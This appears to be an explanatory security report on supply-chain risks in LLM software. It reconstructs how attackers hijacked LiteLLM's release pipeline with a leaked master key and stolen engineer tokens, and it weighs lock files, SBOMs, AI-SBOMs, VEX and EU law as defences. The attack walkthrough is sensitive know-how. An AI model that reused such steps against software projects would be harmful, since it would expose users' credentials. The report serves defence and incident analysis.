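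The attacker then used the owner's access to steal tokens from two engineers. According to The Hacker News' *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens* (2026), the attacker created temporary branches in LiteLLM's internal repositories, ran automated jobs there that sent out the engineers' tokens, and deleted the records of those jobs minutes later.

The attacker next targeted the release pipeline, the automated process that builds and publishes LiteLLM. They wanted it to take its source code from `Berri-AI/litellm`, a lookalike of the official `BerriAI/litellm`. They first tried to get the change approved in the normal way, but the repository's rules were too strict. On October 21, they used the owner's token to override the rules and make the change.

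The attacker still had to get the release approved. Normally, one engineer starts a release and a special account, locked to a device in LiteLLM's office, approves it. Earlier that week, LiteLLM had relaxed this rule to publish fixes more often, so any two engineers could start and approve a release between them. The attacker used one stolen token to start the release and another to approve it.

The stricter rule might not have protected LiteLLM. Jensen and Wang point out that an attacker with the owner's token could have removed the rule, and they think this attacker used separate tokens to avoid conspicuous log entries. Revoking the master key in May would have blocked this method of attack, and a token with narrow permissions would have been far less useful to the attacker.

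### What the October release did

LiteLLM 1.107.0 appeared on PyPI at 11:39 UTC. Like version 1.82.8 in March, it added files that run whenever Python starts. Endor Labs' *LiteLLM 1.107.0 Compromised* notes that a program didn't have to import LiteLLM to trigger the malware. Even pip could trigger it, because pip is a Python program. Park therefore advises deleting the malicious files before using pip to install a clean version.

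The malware collected SSH keys, browser passwords, cloud credentials and tokens for AI coding tools. If it could reach the gateway's database, it also stole the stored keys for model providers. It sent everything to `litellm.dev`, a domain registered eight days earlier that had no connection with the project. On Linux and macOS, a second component checked every hour for a server from which it could download more code.

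Outsiders noticed this release much sooner than they had noticed the March ones, but removing it from PyPI took about as long.

| | LiteLLM, March | Telnyx, March | LiteLLM, October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upload to first report | 1 h 19 min | 1 h 45 min | 26 min |
| First report to quarantine | 1 h 12 min | 1 h 57 min | 1 h 17 min |
| Total time before quarantine | 2 h 32 min | 3 h 42 min | 1 h 43 min |

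The malicious Docker images stayed up until 14:20 UTC, almost an hour longer than the PyPI package. It was early morning in California, and LiteLLM had to wake the people who could remove the images.

*Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026) reports that the security company Wiz counted about 49,000 downloads of the PyPI package. This is not a count of victims. Park notes that it includes downloads by automated build systems and by mirrors, which are servers that copy PyPI. The same machine can also download a package repeatedly. However, the count leaves out people who ran the Docker images.

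The attacker did steal some credentials, and about four and a half hours after the upload was testing Amazon cloud credentials to see which AI models they gave access to. Criminals use stolen accounts to run AI services at the owners' expense. As of October 26, no affected organization had publicly confirmed a breach, but companies don't always disclose stolen credentials, so the lack of confirmations is weak evidence of how many breaches there were.

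### Why a valid signature didn't help

A signature identifies who signed a file, but it doesn't show that the code is safe or that the signer built it from the right source. According to LiteLLM, its own pipeline "built, signed and published" the malicious release in October, so the signatures on the Docker images were genuine. Trusted Publishers also failed because the short-lived credentials went to the real pipeline, which was running the attacker's instructions.

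Comparing the package with LiteLLM's public source code would have exposed the attack, because the official code for version 1.107.0 contained none of the malicious files. After March, LiteLLM had planned to add build provenance, a signed record of how a package was made. That record could have helped only if it named the source repository and someone noticed the extra hyphen.

Since November 15, LiteLLM has signed images without a permanent key. Each release gets a short-lived certificate tied to the official release workflow, and a public log records the signature. LiteLLM's *Docker Image Security Guide* tells users to trust the old key only on images from before the October attack. The new method removes the risk that someone steals the key, but it probably wouldn't have stopped that attack, because the attacker used the official workflow and would have received a valid certificate too.

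Defenses available to users would have worked better. *LiteLLM 1.107.0 war ein Credential-Stealer* (Cornelißen, 2026) recommends using lock files with hashes and waiting a few days before putting new releases into production. The Docker equivalent of a lock file with hashes is to request an image by its digest, a hash of its contents. For about two and a half hours, users who requested `latest` instead could receive the malicious image.

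However, a hash only confirms that a file hasn't changed since the developer locked it. A developer who updated a lock file while version 1.107.0 was on PyPI could have recorded the hash of the malicious file, and every later check against a saved copy would have passed. A waiting period covers that case, although it can delay urgent security fixes, and it works only if somebody examines new releases in the meantime. In October, Lidor Machluf, a researcher at the security company Upwind, did so and reported the attack at 12:06 UTC, before LiteLLM's staff knew about it.

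## Can updates and software inventories keep known flaws out?

A project stays exposed to a known flaw until someone installs a fixed version, and many LLM projects are slow to do so. In *An Empirical Study of Vulnerable Package Dependencies in LLM Repositories* (2025), Liu, Hu and colleagues examined 52 GitHub repositories of open-source language models, including StarCoder and Qwen. They compared the versions named in each project's dependency files with Snyk's database of known vulnerabilities. Of the 33 repositories with such files, 25 (75.8%) allowed at least one vulnerable version. (Elsewhere the paper says 30 repositories had dependency files.) StarCoder, for example, pinned Transformers 4.28.1, which predates the fix for CVE-2023-6730.

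Liu and colleagues found that known flaws affected 19.8% of exact version pins and 28.5% of looser ranges, but these figures don't show that pins are safer. They counted a range as vulnerable if it included any vulnerable version, even if pip would normally install a newer, safe one. If a pin names a vulnerable version, pip installs that version. For accidental flaws, ranges may well be safer than pins on a fresh installation, unless an upper limit excludes the fix.

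Many of the repositories are also old, with an average creation year of 2021, and most of the models came from a review of research papers, so some of this code probably has few users today. A version that looked safe when a developer pinned it can also turn out to be vulnerable years later. The 75.8% is probably due more to people rarely revisiting old dependency files than to carelessness in choosing the versions.

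Only 9 of the 52 repositories had merged a change that fixed a vulnerability. Liu and colleagues searched for words such as "security" and "CVE", read the 914 merged changes they found, and identified 100 that dealt with real vulnerabilities. Their search would miss a version update that didn't mention security, so the true number of repositories is probably higher than 9.

Of those 100 changes, 79 updated a dependency. The median update came 11 days after the fixed version's release, and the slowest took 502 days. The median excludes updates that never happened, so it can make updating look faster than it is. The number of security changes was also almost perfectly correlated with a repository's popularity, so a few very popular projects probably accounted for most of them.

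AI coding assistants may add to the problem. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave ten LLMs 1,000 programming tasks and asked them to specify library versions alongside the code (*Correct Code, Vulnerable Dependencies*). Depending on the model, 36.7% to 55.7% of the tasks resulted in a version with a known CVE, though the tasks used only libraries with at least one CVE on record.

### The years before anyone reports a flaw

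Developers also can't update in response to a flaw until someone has found it. Liu and colleagues found a median of 56.2 months, or about 4.7 years, between the release of the first affected version and Snyk's publication of the flaw. During that time, a scanner that checks for known flaws won't detect the flaw.

The median for Python packages in general was 39 months, according to the earlier analysis of 1,396 vulnerability reports. Liu and colleagues suggest that packages used for LLMs get less scrutiny, which may be true, but their data don't clearly show it. Three packages accounted for 632 of their 890 flaws (71%): TensorFlow, a machine-learning framework from Google; Django, which builds websites; and Ansible, which configures servers. Django and Ansible have little to do with language models. TensorFlow's flaws also came in batches, with one release fixing 117 minor flaws, so their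 median depends heavily on one project's history. The LLM study also came later, which gave researchers more time to find old flaws.

Its figures on fixes are more encouraging. For 68.9% of the flaws, a fixed version was already out when the flaw became public. Another 28% got a fix afterward, typically within a month, and 3.1% never got one. In most cases, then, the remaining job is to find the systems that have the old version and replace it.

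### What an SBOM records

A software bill of materials (SBOM) is a machine-readable list of the components in a piece of software. The current international guidance is CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026), which the US agency published on July 29 with 17 partner agencies. It asks for eight facts about each component. An entry for an old copy of LangChain's core package might look like this:

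| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Name | langchain-core |
| Version | 0.3.80 |
| Producer | LangChain |
| Identifier | `pkg:pypi/langchain-core@0.3.80` |
| Hash algorithm | SHA-256 |
| Hash value | 64 characters calculated from the package file |
| License | MIT |
| Relationship | Included in langchain |

The identifier follows a standard format, so scanners can look it up in vulnerability databases. It refers to version 0.3.80 of the package on PyPI.

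The previous guidance, from 2021, called for only top-level dependencies, the packages that a program requests directly. The new version also calls for transitive dependencies, however deep they go. CISA wants a company to be able to conclude that a new flaw doesn't affect it if the flawed component isn't on the list.

That conclusion is only as reliable as the list. An SBOM made from vLLM's dependency files would include OpenCV but could miss FFmpeg, the video decoder inside it. A tool that examines the compiled files is more likely to find it, so the guidance asks authors to record whether they made the list before or after the software was built. It also asks for a digital signature, which shows that nobody has changed the list since its author signed it, but not that the author included everything. The guidance sets no test for completeness.

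### What an AI-SBOM adds

An AI-SBOM also covers the models and datasets in a system. The idea has had official backing since at least 2023, when CISA argued that SBOMs should include AI models and their data because AI is software (Institute for Security and Technology, *Driving AI Transparency*, 2026). On May 12, 2026, CISA and its counterparts in the other G7 countries jointly published a list of minimum elements for AI-SBOMs (G7 Cybersecurity Working Group, 2026).

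The list has seven groups of elements. One describes the AI-SBOM itself, and the others cover the whole system, its models, datasets, infrastructure, security measures and performance. The entry for a model includes a hash of its weights, how its developers trained it and which earlier model they started from. The entry for a dataset includes where the data came from and whether it contains personal information. The G7 group presents these elements as an addition to an ordinary SBOM, which a company still needs for its software packages.

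Some of these elements could help defend against the attacks in earlier sections. If researchers found malicious code in a model file, for example, a company could search its records for the file's hash. But the list has no separate element for whether the weights are in pickle or safetensors format, so a company would have to add that itself.

The two common SBOM formats, SPDX and CycloneDX, can both describe models, but they organize the information differently. SPDX 3 has an AI profile (a set of fields for models) and a separate profile for datasets. It records each model and dataset as its own item and links them with labeled relationships, such as "trained on", which makes it easy to find the models that used a particular dataset. CycloneDX's version, the ML-BOM, lists a model as another component and attaches a model card, a structured description of the model's design, training data,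 performance and limitations. This format is closer to the model cards that developers already write.

For flaws in packages, the choice between CycloneDX and SPDX matters little, because both formats can record a package's name, version and hash. *TR-03183-2* (2025), a guideline from Germany's cybersecurity agency, BSI, accepts CycloneDX from version 1.6 and SPDX from version 3.0.1. Both versions include the fields for AI.

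*A Security-Oriented Lifecycle Model for Large Language Model Systems* (Batzolis, Drosatos and colleagues, 2026) warns that attackers may forge AI-SBOMs, and that a very detailed AI-SBOM may reveal proprietary information that helps an attacker choose a target.

### What the law requires

The guidance from CISA and the G7 is advice, but in the European Union the Cyber Resilience Act will make SBOMs a legal duty. The Act covers products with digital elements, including software. EU Monitor's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) gives the dates when each part of the Act takes effect, and the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* sets out the reporting rules that began in September 2026.

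| Document | What it asks for | Status |
|---|---|---|
| CISA's minimum elements | An SBOM with all components, including transitive dependencies | Advice, July 29, 2026 |
| G7 Cybersecurity Working Group's list | Added information about models, data and systems | Advice, May 12, 2026 |
| Cyber Resilience Act, reporting rules | A warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are using a flaw, and a full notice within 72 hours | Binding since September 11, 2026 |
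| Cyber Resilience Act, remaining rules | An SBOM with at least the top-level dependencies, and fixes without delay | Binding from December 11, 2027 |

After the first two notices, a manufacturer must submit a final report within 14 days of a fix or other remedy becoming available. The deadlines for those first two notices also apply to severe security incidents, such as an attacker inserting malicious code into the channel that delivers a product's updates.

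The SBOM duty is weaker than the advice. According to the text on cyberresilienceact.eu, the list must be machine-readable and cover "at the very least the top-level dependencies". The manufacturer of a product that includes vLLM could meet that minimum without listing OpenCV or FFmpeg. Customers may not see the list either, because the Act's second annex, reproduced by Springlex (2024), lets the manufacturer decide whether to share it with users.

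The Act does not separately require an AI-SBOM. According to the European Union's official text, high-risk AI systems that count as products with digital elements should meet the Act's general cybersecurity requirements. These include an ordinary SBOM, but not the G7's elements for models and datasets.

### Four cases

SBOMs work best on flaws like the one in LangChain in December 2025, where the advisory named the package, `langchain-core`, and the versions that fixed the flaw. A scanner could compare these with the example entry above and flag version 0.3.80 at once. But an SBOM that listed only top-level components, as EU law will allow, could include `langchain` and miss `langchain-core`. The scanner also needs a correct advisory, and one record called PyTorch's package `pytorch` instead of `torch`.

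ShadowMQ is a harder case because the code that SGLang's developers copied from vLLM doesn't appear in SGLang's dependency list. In a footnote, CISA recommends treating copied code as a dependency and suggests that authors list it as if it were their own modified version of the other project. SGLang's developers could have done this, since a comment in the file named vLLM as the source. Even then, a scanner would have warned them only if it applied vLLM's advisories to modified copies. This approach also depends on developers recording what they copy, which seems optimistic when they paste in code to save time.

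The fake `torchtriton` package would have passed a check of its name, because the attacker had registered the name that PyTorch's builds required. The download source or the hash could have exposed it. The 2026 minimum elements include the hash but have no separate field for the download server, although SPDX and CycloneDX can both record it. A tool that listed the packages on an infected machine would have recorded the hash of the attacker's file, and the mismatch would have appeared only if someone compared that hash with the hash of PyTorch's own file.

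Comparing the name, producer and hash with those of the official release would not have exposed the malicious LiteLLM 1.107.0, because it came out of LiteLLM's official pipeline and matched on all three. Checking an accurate SBOM would not have revealed the attack before it was first reported.

Afterward, a company with up-to-date SBOMs could search them for version 1.107.0 and quickly learn which machines had installed it, and so which passwords and keys to replace. It would also need to keep its old SBOMs, because if a team had already upgraded to a clean version, its newest SBOM would show nothing wrong, even though the malware might have stolen the keys days earlier.

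These results fit the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group's caution that an SBOM for AI isn't enough by itself and has to feed into tools such as vulnerability scanners. That combination could save a lot of searching when a flaw is accidental, but it mostly speeds up the cleanup when a release is malicious.

### Does a listed flaw matter in this product?

A scanner that matches versions will also warn about many flaws that can't do any harm. For example, it would flag CVE-2023-6730 in a chat application with an old copy of Transformers, even if the application never calls the document-search function that contains the flaw.

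The Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange (VEX) is a format for answering such warnings. A VEX statement names a product and a vulnerability and gives one of four statuses: affected, not affected, fixed or under investigation. The chat application's developer could declare it "not affected" and explain that it never runs the vulnerable code. Customers' scanners can read the statement and drop the warning. CISA recommends using VEX statements alongside SBOMs so that people don't spend time on risks that don't apply to them.

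Yanzhe Hu and colleagues counted 1,336 packages downstream of the Transformers flaw, but their count did not show in which of them an attacker could reach the flawed code. VEX in effect adds that information. Someone with the right skills has to assess each product, and a mistaken "not affected" is worse than no statement because it suppresses a correct warning.

Whether a flaw makes a product vulnerable can also depend on the customer's settings. For example, the vLLM flaw in the ShadowMQ group is dangerous only with certain settings. A vendor that ships vLLM inside a product can rule out the danger if it controls those settings. Otherwise, it can only tell customers which settings are dangerous and leave them to check their own.

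### Patch at once, or wait?

Inventories and VEX statements help a team decide what to update but not when, and two good pieces of advice on timing conflict. In the recitals of the Cyber Resilience Act, the European Union calls installing security updates "as soon as possible" one of the most important things users can do, while PyPI suggests waiting three days. A team that updates immediately could have installed LiteLLM 1.107.0 within minutes, but waiting could leave a server open to attack when the fix is already on PyPI.

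In practice, the conflict comes up less often than it seems, and a short wait does little harm for most updates. Most of the flaws in Liu and colleagues' data had a fix before they became public, so the three-day wait will sometimes be over by the time attackers can read about the flaw. Half of the updates in that study also came 11 or more days after the fixed release, so a three-day rule need not have delayed them.

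Waiting to install a new release is hardest to justify when it fixes a serious flaw in an exposed system. Three days is a long time to leave a server with the vLLM video flaw on the public internet. The company could block outside requests to the server or switch off the video model until the wait is over. If it can't do either, it should probably install the fix immediately, because a known, reachable flaw is a greater risk than the small chance that the release is malicious.

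Maintainers can make that choice easier by releasing security fixes separately from new features, as the European Union wants manufacturers to do where they can. A release that changes only a few lines is quicker for an outsider to check and less likely to break the programs that depend on it.

However, updates labeled as security fixes shouldn't skip the wait automatically, because attackers can use that label too. Someone should first confirm that an independent database lists the flaw and names that version as the fix, then compare the package with the project's public source code. For LiteLLM 1.107.0, that comparison would have revealed malicious files that weren't in the official code.
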